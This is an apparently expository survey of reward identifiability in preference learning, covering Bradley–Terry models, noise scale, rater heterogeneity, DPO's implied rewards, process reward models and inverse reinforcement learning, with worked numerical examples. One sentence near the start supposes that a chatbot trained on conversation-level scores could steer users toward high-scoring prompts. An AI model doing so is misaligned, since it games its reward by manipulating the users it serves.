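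The same thing can happen if a developer blocks all chatbot responses that score below zero. Suppose a careful answer to a medical question scores 1 and a reckless one scores −1. If the fitted constant for that prompt is 3, the scores become 4 and 2, and both answers pass the filter. Average scores can also mislead when chatbots answer different prompts. The constants cancel from the difference between two chatbots' averages if both answer the same prompts, but not if one answers mostly coding questions and the other mostly medical ones. A chatbot trained to maximize its total score over a conversation could also gain by steering users towards prompts with high constants.

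In practice, a neural network will probably give similar constants to similar prompts, but because of its design and training, not the raters' choices. A developer could fix the constants with an anchor, for example by assuming that "I can't help with that" has a score of zero for every prompt. As with anchors in econometrics, this assumption is probably false. Refusing may be the best possible response to a request for instructions for making a poison, but it is a poor response to a request for a soup recipe.

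### The noise scale

As in any logit model, a rater's choices depend only on the difference in reward divided by the scale of her noise. If that scale were the same for all prompts and raters, it would only set the unit of reward, but some prompts are harder to judge than others, so the scale varies.

Suppose the better response is 2 points ahead on each of two prompts. The noise scale is 1 on the first prompt, a simple factual question, and 4 on the second, a long legal argument. Raters choose the better response 88% of the time on the first and 62% on the second. A reward model that assumes equal noise fits differences of 2 and 0.5, so it treats the legal improvement as a quarter as important because raters were less certain about it. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and τ is 1, the trained chatbot will also give the better response 88% of the time on the first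 prompt and 62% on the second.

Raters also differ in how noisy they are. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each rater a competence that multiplies the difference in reward, like the trust weights described earlier. If two raters judge the same pair and their log odds are 2 and 0.5, the first is four times as competent as the second. The data still don't determine the common scale of rewards and competences, so the method resets the rewards to a standard size after each round of fitting. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* proves that, for a fixed set of comparisons, only this scale, including its sign, and a constant are undetermined. In its policy-learning experiments, however, no two raters judged the same pair, so comparing raters relies on the reward function they are assumed to share.

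*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) adapts an econometric model in which the noise is a function of observed characteristics. The model can separate noise from reward only if the assumed function is right. If noise can vary freely from prompt to prompt, a large reward difference with a lot of noise fits the data exactly as well as a small difference with little noise.

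Comparisons with a fixed standard can solve the problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own mean and standard deviation and proves that pairwise choices do not determine both. It adds two anchors, the probabilities that the response exceeds two fixed thresholds. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent". If 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, a normal distribution must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% put it above 0, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The anchors also fix the constant for each prompt, provided raters apply the same standards to every prompt.

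### Raters who want different things

So far, all raters have shared the same reward function. Now suppose that 60% of them prefer a short answer to a detailed one by 2 points, and 40% prefer the detailed answer by 6 points. The pooled probability of choosing the short answer is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.529.

A single logistic model therefore scores the short answer 0.12 points higher, although the detailed answer's average reward is 1.2 points higher. If the minority preferred the detailed answer by only 3 points, the pooled probability of choosing the short answer would rise by less than two percentage points. The logistic curve is nearly flat for large reward differences, so strong preferences affect the probability little more than moderate ones do. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard approach can give too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong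 ones.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average reward across types of user is the best target for a single chatbot, but that reaching it requires additional information about the raters. The average also depends on a normalization, because each type's rewards are measured relative to the noise in its choices. If 40% of raters appear to care three times as much as the others, they may really care more, or they may just answer more consistently.

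A mixture of logistic raters also doesn't behave like one logistic rater. Suppose half the raters prefer response A to B with log odds of 2 and B to C with log odds of 2, and the other half are indifferent among all three. The pooled probability is 0.69 for both A over B and B over C, which gives log odds of 0.80 for each. In a single logistic model, the log odds of A over C are the sum of these two, 1.60, which gives a probability of 0.83. The actual pooled probability is 0.74.

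No single set of scores fits all three numbers, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the raters saw. If they compared only A with C, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.05. If they compared only neighbouring responses, the gap is 1.60, and if they saw all three pairs equally often, it is about 1.26. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the fit in general as the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual choice probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

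The closest model can be a poor summary of what people want. Rawat reviews a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model whose scores are weighted sums of features can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. This can happen when the raters disagree about other responses.

### What it takes to find the types

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what anonymous choices reveal about why raters disagree. If raters split 50:50 on a pair of responses, there are at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different reaction from the developer.

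| Explanation | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, contradicts herself | Raters choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's preference fluctuates | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Raters may disagree about two chatbot responses because their answers are noisy, because their preferences differ persistently, or because many of them have no preference. The developer can average out noise. If preferences differ, she might train different chatbots for different users, and if raters have no preference, she should ask a better question. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same raters again reveals how much of the disagreement is persistent, and that allowing them to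 abstain reveals how many have no preference. The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given her type. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, noise in that answer will look like a lasting preference.

Finding out what each type prefers takes more data. Suppose there are two types of rater and three pairs of responses. There are seven unknowns: the share of the first type and each type's choice probability on each pair. If every rater judges all three pairs, there are eight possible patterns of answers, which give seven independent frequencies. With only two pairs, there would be five unknowns and three independent frequencies. Econometricians therefore use panel data, which follow the same people through several choices. The analyst still has to assume that types are stable, that the number of types is known, and that answers are independent within each type.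 For three pairs to be enough, the two types must also differ on every pair.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that without a limit on the number of rater types, binary comparisons are not enough and raters need to judge three responses at a time. For example, suppose half the raters give a short, a medium and a long answer scores of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half give them −3, 0 and 3. Every pairwise comparison splits 50:50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if raters pick the best of the three, only 5% choose the medium answer, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent.

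### Choosing from more than two responses

Choices among three responses reveal more about the raters, but a standard reward model fitted to them can be worse than one fitted to pairs. This is because the logistic formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet. Half the people like dogs and half like cats, so if the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets 50%. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices and leave "dog" with 50%, but a logistic model with equal scores gives each word a third. The model assumes that the random part of a person's preference is independent for each response, but someone who likes "cat" will like "feline" for the same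 reason.

This can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another, and raters choose among two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular messages get 30% of the choices each and the other gets 40%, so a logistic model scores the less popular kind higher, by log(4/3) = 0.29. With one message of each kind, the choices split 60:40 and the model correctly scores the less popular kind lower, by 0.41.

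Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever raters choose among three or more messages generated at random. For three messages, their condition simplifies to

p < (1 + ζ)/3,

where p is the share of people who prefer the popular kind and ζ is the share of generated messages that are of that kind. If 90% of the messages are of the popular kind, a majority of up to 63% loses. The better the chatbot already is at producing what most people want, the larger the majority has to be.

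The same effect appeared in experiments with real language models. When raters chose between one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the reward model learned to score GPT-4's higher. When they chose among one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model could score GPT-3.5's higher, even though most raters preferred GPT-4's. For example, if 70% of raters prefer GPT-4's style and split evenly among its three responses, each of those gets about 23% of the choices, and the GPT-3.5 response gets 30%.

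Pairwise comparisons avoid this reversal, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual procedure of fitting a reward model to pairs and then maximizing the reward. But pairwise data can't identify the types of rater that choices among three responses would. To recover this information from longer lists, a developer needs a model that allows for different types of rater instead of the standard formula.

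### Preference data beside other training signals

Liu and colleagues describe two training signals that developers now use besides human comparisons. In the first, a language model replaces the human rater, which is much cheaper and has matched human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. The comparisons then identify the AI judge's preferences, including its biases, so many systems keep some human supervision. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 method that combines many AI judgements with a few reliable human ones.

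The second signal is a verifiable reward, which developers use mainly for mathematics and programming. A program checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Developers don't have to infer this reward from choices, and its zero and unit are the same for every prompt. But it covers only what a program can check, so developers still need preference data for qualities such as tone and helpfulness.

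The noise scale matters again when the two signals are combined. Suppose a developer adds the correctness reward to the preference score. Raters like a fluent wrong answer 2 points more than a clumsy correct one, and the correctness reward favors the correct answer by 1 point. If the noise scale is 1, the fitted preference is 2 points and the wrong answer scores higher overall. If the noise scale is 4, the fitted preference shrinks to 0.5 and the correct answer scores higher. The constant c(x) still cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt, but which answer scores higher depends on how consistently the raters answered.

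## Direct preference optimization and rewards read off a policy's probabilities

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method, usually called DPO. The trained chatbot's probabilities imply a score for every response, and other researchers have begun to use these scores as rewards for training. Whether that is sensible depends on which of the many equivalent rewards the scores represent.

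### From a penalized objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the objective in the previous section, the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Papers on DPO use β instead of τ for the penalty weight. This β is not a discount factor. The derivation takes four steps.

1. For a prompt x, the objective is the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses y that the policy π produces.
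2. The solution from the previous section is π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). It is the best policy because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π\*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π\*.
3. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
4. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

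P(y₁ over y₂) = logistic function of [β log(π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))].

The method depends on this cancellation because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which no one could compute for a real chatbot. A program can now adjust the chatbot's own parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Pairs that the chatbot ranks wrongly count for more. If a pair's log ratios, multiplied by β, differ by 2.2, the pair gets a weight of 0.1 when the order is right and 0.9 when it is wrong.

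In Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' tests on Reddit posts, the language model GPT-4 preferred a DPO-trained chatbot's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a chatbot trained with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On news articles, which neither chatbot had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

### Which reward the method picks

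The reward implied by a trained chatbot is r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Many other rewards would explain the same choices, because each prompt has a free constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that each such class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that can be written as a log ratio. It satisfies

Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = 1, summing over all responses y.

The average of exp(r̂/β), weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is 1. Each term in the sum is π(y|x), so this condition means that the chatbot's probabilities sum to 1. Adding a nonzero constant c to the rewards for a prompt would multiply the sum by exp(c/β), so no other member of the class satisfies the condition.

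Suppose the true reward in the previous section's medical question is 1 for the careful answer and −1 for the reckless one, and β is 1. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the implied rewards are 0.57 and −1.43. If it gives the careful answer 90% probability, they are 0.09 and −1.91. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the careful answer has a lower implied reward in the second because its probability was already high before training. An implied reward of zero means only that training left the response's probability unchanged.

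The normalization also explains the odd reward levels in Rawat's engine-replacement example, because it lowers both rewards at low mileage by 0.76 and raises both at high mileage by 0.10.

The DPO condition follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one, so it isn't a claim about anyone's utility that could be false, as an econometrician's assumption that quitting has zero reward is. It depends on π_ref and β, which the developer chose for other reasons. When β is very large, the condition approaches the one that van der Laan and colleagues use, which sets the reference model's average reward to zero. When β is very small, it sets the best response's reward to zero, as with optimal advantages. Developers can safely use the implied rewards wherever a per-prompt constant cancels, but the levels of those rewards don't measure how well off a user is.

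Implied rewards can fall even for responses that raters like. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implied reward equals −β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it must become negative as training changes the chatbot. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. DPO then tends to lower the probability of those responses, though it lowers the probability of the rejected ones more.

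### The same log ratio, token by token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues apply the method to single tokens. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is always s with a added at the end. There is no discounting. Define

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), and V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/β),

with V = 0 once the response is finished. These are the action value and value in the penalized problem, and the best policy is π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((q(s,a) − V(s))/β). Taking logarithms gives

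β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The log ratio of a token is therefore an advantage, and also a shaped reward with V as the potential. When the log ratios are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving the total reward minus V(prompt). V(prompt) is the same for both responses in a pair, so the loss on whole responses is the same as before.

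Suppose the answer to the question about the South African president has two tokens, a first name and a surname. The reference model samples each at random from two options, and β is 1. "Cyril Ramaphosa" has a total reward of 2, and the other three combinations have a total reward of 0. Here are two ways to divide those totals into token rewards, along with the log ratios that DPO would learn from unlimited data.

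| Token | Reward for finishing correctly | Reward for starting correctly | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyril" | 0 | 2 | 0.48 |
| "Jacob" | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| "Ramaphosa" after "Cyril" | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| "Zuma" after "Cyril" | 0 | −2 | −1.43 |
| Either surname after "Jacob" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward gives nothing until the name is complete. The second gives 2 points for "Cyril" and subtracts them if "Zuma" follows. Under both rewards, a rater prefers the right name to any of the others 88% of the time, and the best policy writes "Cyril" with probability 0.81 and then "Ramaphosa" with probability 0.88. The log ratios for each name add up to its total reward minus 0.95, so they too fit the rater's choices and lead to the same policy. The log ratio of 0.48 for "Cyril" doesn't show whether the rater valued that token for itself or only because it could lead to the right name.

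The log ratio for "Cyril" also depends on the reference model. If that model wrote "Ramaphosa" after "Cyril" only 1% of the time, the log ratio would fall from 0.48 to 0.03, with no change in anyone's preferences.

In principle a developer could still use exact log ratios to train another chatbot. Shaped rewards failed in the corridor example because the door jammed and moving no longer led to the room. Adding a token to a text has the same result whichever model does it, so the telescoping sum still works, provided that the new training sums rewards over whole responses without discounting. The argument fails if a user's replies or a tool's output come between the chatbot's tokens, because the probabilities of those replies and outputs can change.

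Real data are also limited. Suppose raters compare only "Cyril Ramaphosa" with "Jacob Zuma" and prefer the first 88% of the time. One policy that fits writes "Cyril" 88% of the time and picks the surname at random. Another picks the first name at random and writes "Ramaphosa" 88% of the time, regardless of the first name. The first policy writes "Cyril Zuma" in 44% of its answers, and the second writes "Jacob Ramaphosa" in 44%. Both fit the data equally well, so the policy that training produces depends on the network's design and starting weights.

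Even so, the learned log ratios can be informative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about whether to negotiate a $38,000 job offer, and changed it to mention a $250,000 offer and a management position. The log ratios of a DPO-trained model changed at both errors and little elsewhere. This was a qualitative check on a few texts. They also found that keeping five candidate texts at a time during generation, instead of one, raised the win rate of the model's summaries by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell.

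### Contrastive Preference Learning

DPO needs pairs that start from the same prompt. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, extend the idea to segments that can start anywhere, by assuming that raters judge by regret. Their agent receives an entropy bonus with weight α, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so its best policy satisfies

A(s,a) = α log π(a|s).

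Replacing each advantage in the regret rule with a log probability gives the score

u = α × Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

and a program fits π to the choices with the usual logistic formula. It never has to compute a reward or a value function.

Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 also removes the free constant. In the earlier example of the agent that bumps into a wall, the fit can't add 1.2 to every advantage, because the probabilities would then sum to more than 1. If the entropy bonus is replaced with a penalty for diverging from a reference model, DPO is the special case in which both segments are single actions taken from the same state.

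Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from a regret rater identify the best policy for her reward and the advantage of every action in every state. They identify the reward itself only up to potential shaping. Hejna and colleagues also prove that, with any amount of data, the fitted policy is the best one for some reward. This guarantee is weak because every policy π, including Zurcher's, is the best one for the reward α log π.

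If the rater judges by partial return, the log probabilities will follow rewards instead of advantages. In the corridor, where waiting has the higher reward, the fitted policy would mostly wait, so the agent would miss the room. The method also assumes that the analyst knows the rater's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues concede would be difficult to communicate in practice.

Limited data can also leave several policies that fit equally well. Suppose there are three actions in a state and raters compare only the first two, with evenly split answers. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes an action that no one has judged. Hejna and colleagues break such ties by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number below 1, which favours policies that stick to actions in the data. Like an anchor, this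 is the analyst's assumption, but it concerns which actions are safe to take rather than what they are worth.

They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two segments and direct access to the robot's state, it beat earlier methods on five of the six. In tests with camera images, it trained 1.6 times as fast as the main alternative, which learns a reward first, and had about a quarter as many parameters. But a program generated the comparisons by judging regret, so they followed the assumed rule exactly.

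Results with human answers were mixed. On one data set for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method scored 109, compared with 89 and 87 for two reward-based methods. On a data set for a two-legged walker, it scored 48, and the others scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the walker data followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret.

### Log ratios as rewards for each step

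When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer but not the steps. A process reward model scores the steps, usually after training on step-by-step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes "implicit" models that don't need these labels and rely instead on weaker signals, such as whether the final answer was right. Several use log ratios.

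*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model so that the log ratio of a whole solution predicts its outcome, then uses the log ratio of each step as that step's reward. The resulting models outperformed the baselines on the MATH competition problems and took fewer resources to develop. Training on additional step labels did not improve them. But the training problems had to be relevant to the later task, which suggests that the learned scores do not always transfer to other tasks.

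DPO's comparisons constrain only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, whereas fitting log ratios to right-or-wrong labels pushes each response's own score up or down. If every attempt at an easy problem succeeds, fitting the labels would require every score to be positive. This is impossible because exp(r̂/β) must average 1 under the reference model.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, identify a more general weakness, which is that training constrains only the total score for a whole solution, while developers use the scores of its parts. Many different sets of part scores add up to the same total. Their alternative, IPVRM, averages the log ratios of the tokens up to each point in a solution and trains this average to predict whether the final answer will be right. Every point gets the same label, even those before a mistake, because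 the score predicts the final outcome and does not judge the latest step. The reward for a token is then the change in the sum of the log ratios, rather than in the average. When they retrain IPVRM alongside the policy, they also add a term for each prompt, based on the policy's current success rate, to set the overall level of the scores, which log ratios alone cannot do.

One study compared several kinds of reward on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One of the methods, EndoRM, computes its rewards from a language model's logits, the raw scores that determine its next-token probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had shown that any model's logits are the correct action values for some reward, but that reward may not be one that anyone wants.

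| Source of the reward | Accuracy when choosing the best of several solutions | Score for locating errors | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer only | – | – | 14.5 |
| DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 26.3 | 27.8 | 14.0 |
| Log ratios fitted to outcomes | 25.1 | 25.4 | 13.3 |
| Logits (EndoRM) | 21.2 | 30.6 | – |
| Forecast at every token (IPVRM) | 28.1 | 39.1 | 16.3 |

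(All figures are out of 100. The two accuracy columns use different sets of problems. In the last column, training combined each step reward with the correctness reward.)

The methods differed only moderately on the candidate solutions in the first column, which came from the same model that had produced the training data. On the error-finding test, which used solutions in a different format, the two methods trained only on whole solutions did much worse than IPVRM. Further training with their step rewards also gave worse results than rewarding correctness alone. The gaps were smaller with the larger Qwen3-8B. DPO scored 42.4 on finding errors and IPVRM scored 45.6, and further training with either method's step rewards gave better results than rewarding correctness alone. Gao, Chen and colleagues summarize earlier work, including *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*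 (2025), as finding that rewards based on log ratios can rely on superficial features of the wording and so generalize worse than an ordinary reward model.

IPVRM doesn't completely remove the mismatch, since it trains a per-token average but then uses changes in the sum. Its forecasts are also about the model that wrote the training solutions, so the reward depends on the policy, whereas the correctness of an answer doesn't. A stronger model might recover from a step that usually led the first one to a wrong answer, so Gao, Chen and colleagues keep updating the forecasts as the policy changes.

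*AgentRM* (2025) applies the same decomposition to agents that act in an environment. It samples 16 attempts at each task, trains on how much of the task each attempt completed, and treats each action's log ratio as its advantage. But an agent's outcome can depend partly on luck, such as whether a web search returns a useful page. An action's log ratio depends only on the situation in which the agent took it, so it cannot account for what happened next. If an analyst fits the sum of the log ratios to the outcomes of a few attempts, the actions' scores will partly reflect luck, as happened with the first version of regret that Knox and colleagues considered.

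### When direct and two-stage training differ

DPO and the usual two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then optimizes against it, have the same ideal solution. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that this equivalence can fail when a model cannot represent that solution.

If the reward model is adequate but the policy is too limited, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. Suppose a small chatbot cannot tell two prompts apart, so it must give answer A with the same probability on both. A is 4 points better than B on the first prompt and 1 point worse on the second. Let β be 1 and let the reference model choose at random. The two-stage method averages the two differences to get 1.5 points and gives A with probability 0.82. DPO matches the raters' average probability of preferring A,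 which is (0.98 + 0.27)/2 = 0.63. If B's reward is set to zero on both prompts, the average penalized reward is 0.91 for DPO and 1.01 for the two-stage method. DPO does worse because the flat part of the logistic curve gives the 4-point advantage too little weight, as it did with raters who want different things. Shi and colleagues show that collecting new comparisons from the current policy during training does not always close the gap.

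If instead the policy is adequate but the reward model is too limited, DPO does better because it doesn't use the reward model. When the policy and the reward model are too limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well, although DPO with fresh comparisons can beat both.

The methods can also differ when both models are adequate but data are scarce. A reward model has to learn only what raters like, while a policy has to learn q at each token, which combines the reward with what the reference model is likely to write next, as the score for "Cyril" did. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the first token has d features but only k of them affect its reward. With n comparisons, a reward learner that looks for a few important features has an error of at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n. Ignoring constants, these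 bounds favour the reward model when n is below d²/(k log d), which is about a million comparisons if 10 of 10,000 features matter. For larger n, the bounds don't show which method is better.

Shi and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The two-stage method outperformed DPO when they froze half the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned raters' preferences better than DPO's log ratios did, especially when there were fewer comparisons. The models were small, but Shi and colleagues cite larger studies that found similar patterns.

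DPO's win over PPO in the original 2023 paper has been attributed to a weak reward model. That can't be the full explanation, because in the same experiment, which trained models to write positive film reviews, DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. The theory assumes that each method finds the best solution available to it, and reinforcement learning often doesn't.

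## Extra data that separate reward from value and reveal the discount factor

Harold Zurcher's decisions and a regret rater's comparisons reveal only advantages, which leaves the value V(s) undetermined in each state. An analyst can fill this gap by assuming the reward of an anchor action, or by finding a situation in which the values change but the reward does not and comparing people's choices before and after the change.

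### A second environment

Suppose a regret rater judges four actions in the corridor (state 1) and the pleasant room (state 2), with γ = 0.9. Then the door jams, so pushing it from the corridor leaves the agent there. The way out of the room still works. The rater learns about the jam and judges the same actions again.

| State | Action | Advantage, door works | Advantage, door jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
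| 1 | stay | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | move | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | stay | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | move | −2.8 | −10 |

From the first set of comparisons, the analyst learns the advantages but not V(1) or V(2). Whatever values she picks, the reward r(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γV(s′) fits. According to this formula, waiting in the corridor earns more than pushing the door by

−0.8 − 0.9 × [V(1) − V(2)].

Once the door is jammed, both actions lead to the corridor, so the later rewards are the same. The gap of 1 between the two advantages must therefore be a gap in immediate reward. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives V(1) − V(2) = −2. V(2) is still free, but changing it only adds the same constant to all four rewards. V(2) = 10 gives the true rewards, and V(2) = 20 makes each one 1 higher.

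Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result for agents that follow the logit rule. They consider two agents with the same reward but different transition laws or discount factors. If the two environments differ enough, the choices of both agents together determine the reward up to a constant, or show that no single reward fits both. "Enough" has an exact meaning. Take two functions w and w̃ that assign a number to each state and satisfy

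w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

where the tildes mark the second environment. If this always forces at least one of the functions to be constant, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing.

That definition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. Each state-action pair gives one equation, setting the rewards in the two environments equal. The unknowns are the values of the states in each environment, so there are |S| × |A| equations and 2|S| unknowns. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the corridor example the rank is 3, as required. The matrix contains only transition probabilities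 and discount factors, so a developer can run the test before collecting any choices.

In simulations by Rolland and colleagues, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions passed. A 10-by-10 grid also passed, with 20% random movement in one environment and 40% in the other.

Passing the test guarantees an answer only if the analyst knows the advantages exactly. If the door jams only 1% of the time, the two environments still pass, but an error of 0.01 in a measured advantage can shift the estimate of V(1) − V(2) by more than 1. If the door always jams, an error of that size in the advantage of pushing shifts the estimate by about 0.01. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, and Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test for analysts who have only estimates of the transition probabilities.

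Historical data may not include a second environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it much, so records of Danish car purchases contain little direct evidence of how people would behave under a lower tax.

### When no number of environments is enough

Some parts of a reward never affect a choice. Suppose it rains on some days, whatever the agent does, and the agent loses 5 points on each rainy day. The expected loss is the same under every policy, so the agent behaves as it would if rain had no effect on its reward. This is true however often it rains. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state, no number of agents or environments is enough to identify the reward.

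*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains such failures in terms of shaping. A second environment normally helps because a shaped reward that is consistent with the old choices is no longer consistent with the new ones. It doesn't help if some potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward. The dislike of rain is an example, because in each climate it amounts to shaping with a potential equal to the total loss from rain the agent expects from then on. A partial-return rater could easily reveal the dislike by comparing a wet clip with an otherwise identical dry one.

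This limit is less serious if the aim is to train an agent for a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to two environments is guaranteed to produce the best policy in a third if and only if watching an agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent. The data never identified the reward, but after four agents, each under a different wind pattern, further agents added no information. The fitted reward then produced the right policy under a new wind pattern. They suspect that the number of agents needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

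They found the same result in a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The test required a rank of 799 and the two environments gave a rank of only 552, yet the fitted reward predicted behaviour in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same data identified it exactly. In all these simulations, the agents followed the assumed model perfectly.

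### Why choices fit any discount factor

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the discount factor γ. If she doesn't, she can't learn it from an agent's choices in one environment. Suppose she sees the advantages with the door working and assumes, as an anchor, that staying earns 0 in both states. Then for each value of γ, exactly one reward function fits those advantages.

| Assumed γ | Stay in corridor | Go through door | Stay in room | Leave room |
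|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | −3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −10 |

Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that for any choice probabilities and any discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1, some reward function reproduces those probabilities. To learn about γ, the analyst needs two situations in which the agent's immediate reward is the same but its prospects differ. If its choices also differ, the agent must care about the future, and the analyst can infer how much from the size of the difference.

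Magnac and Thesmar turned this idea into an equation. The log odds of choosing action a over the anchor depend on the reward and on γ times the expected value of the next state. The value of the next state has two parts. One is what the agent would get by taking the anchor action there. The other is the extra benefit of being free to choose, which in the logit model equals −log π(anchor|s′) and so can be computed from the data. The log odds are therefore

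γ × D(s) + U(s),

where D(s) is how much more of this extra benefit the agent can expect after a than after the anchor, and U(s) is everything else. If U is the same in two states, it cancels when the analyst subtracts one state's log odds from the other's. Only γ is then unknown.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives an example with three states. Between two of the states, the log odds differ by 0.0400 and D differs by 0.1291, so γ = 0.0400/0.1291 = 0.31.

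Abbring and Daljord object that it is hard to tell whether U is the same in both states, because U includes the value of taking the anchor action in the next period, which depends on all later rewards. Applied economists usually give arguments about the immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord therefore assume only that the immediate reward is the same in the two states, while keeping the anchor's reward at zero. The value of taking the anchor action next period then no longer cancels, and because it depends on γ, the equation is no longer linear in γ.

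In Abbring and Daljord's example, two discount factors satisfy the restriction, 0.34 and 0.95. With γ = 0.34, the difference in the agent's prospects between the two states is worth about 0.12, but the agent gives it little weight. With γ = 0.95, long-run effects in the opposite direction shrink the difference to about 0.04, and the agent gives it nearly full weight. Multiplying the difference by γ gives about 0.04 in both cases. Abbring and Daljord prove that such a restriction leaves a finite number of candidate discount factors, apart from values very close to 1.

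Sometimes only one candidate discount factor remains. When Zurcher replaces an engine, the mileage returns to zero, so his prospects afterward don't depend on the mileage before the replacement, and the equation is again linear in the discount factor. But the analyst has to know two mileages at which operating an engine costs the same, and Abbring and Daljord concede that this is questionable for buses.

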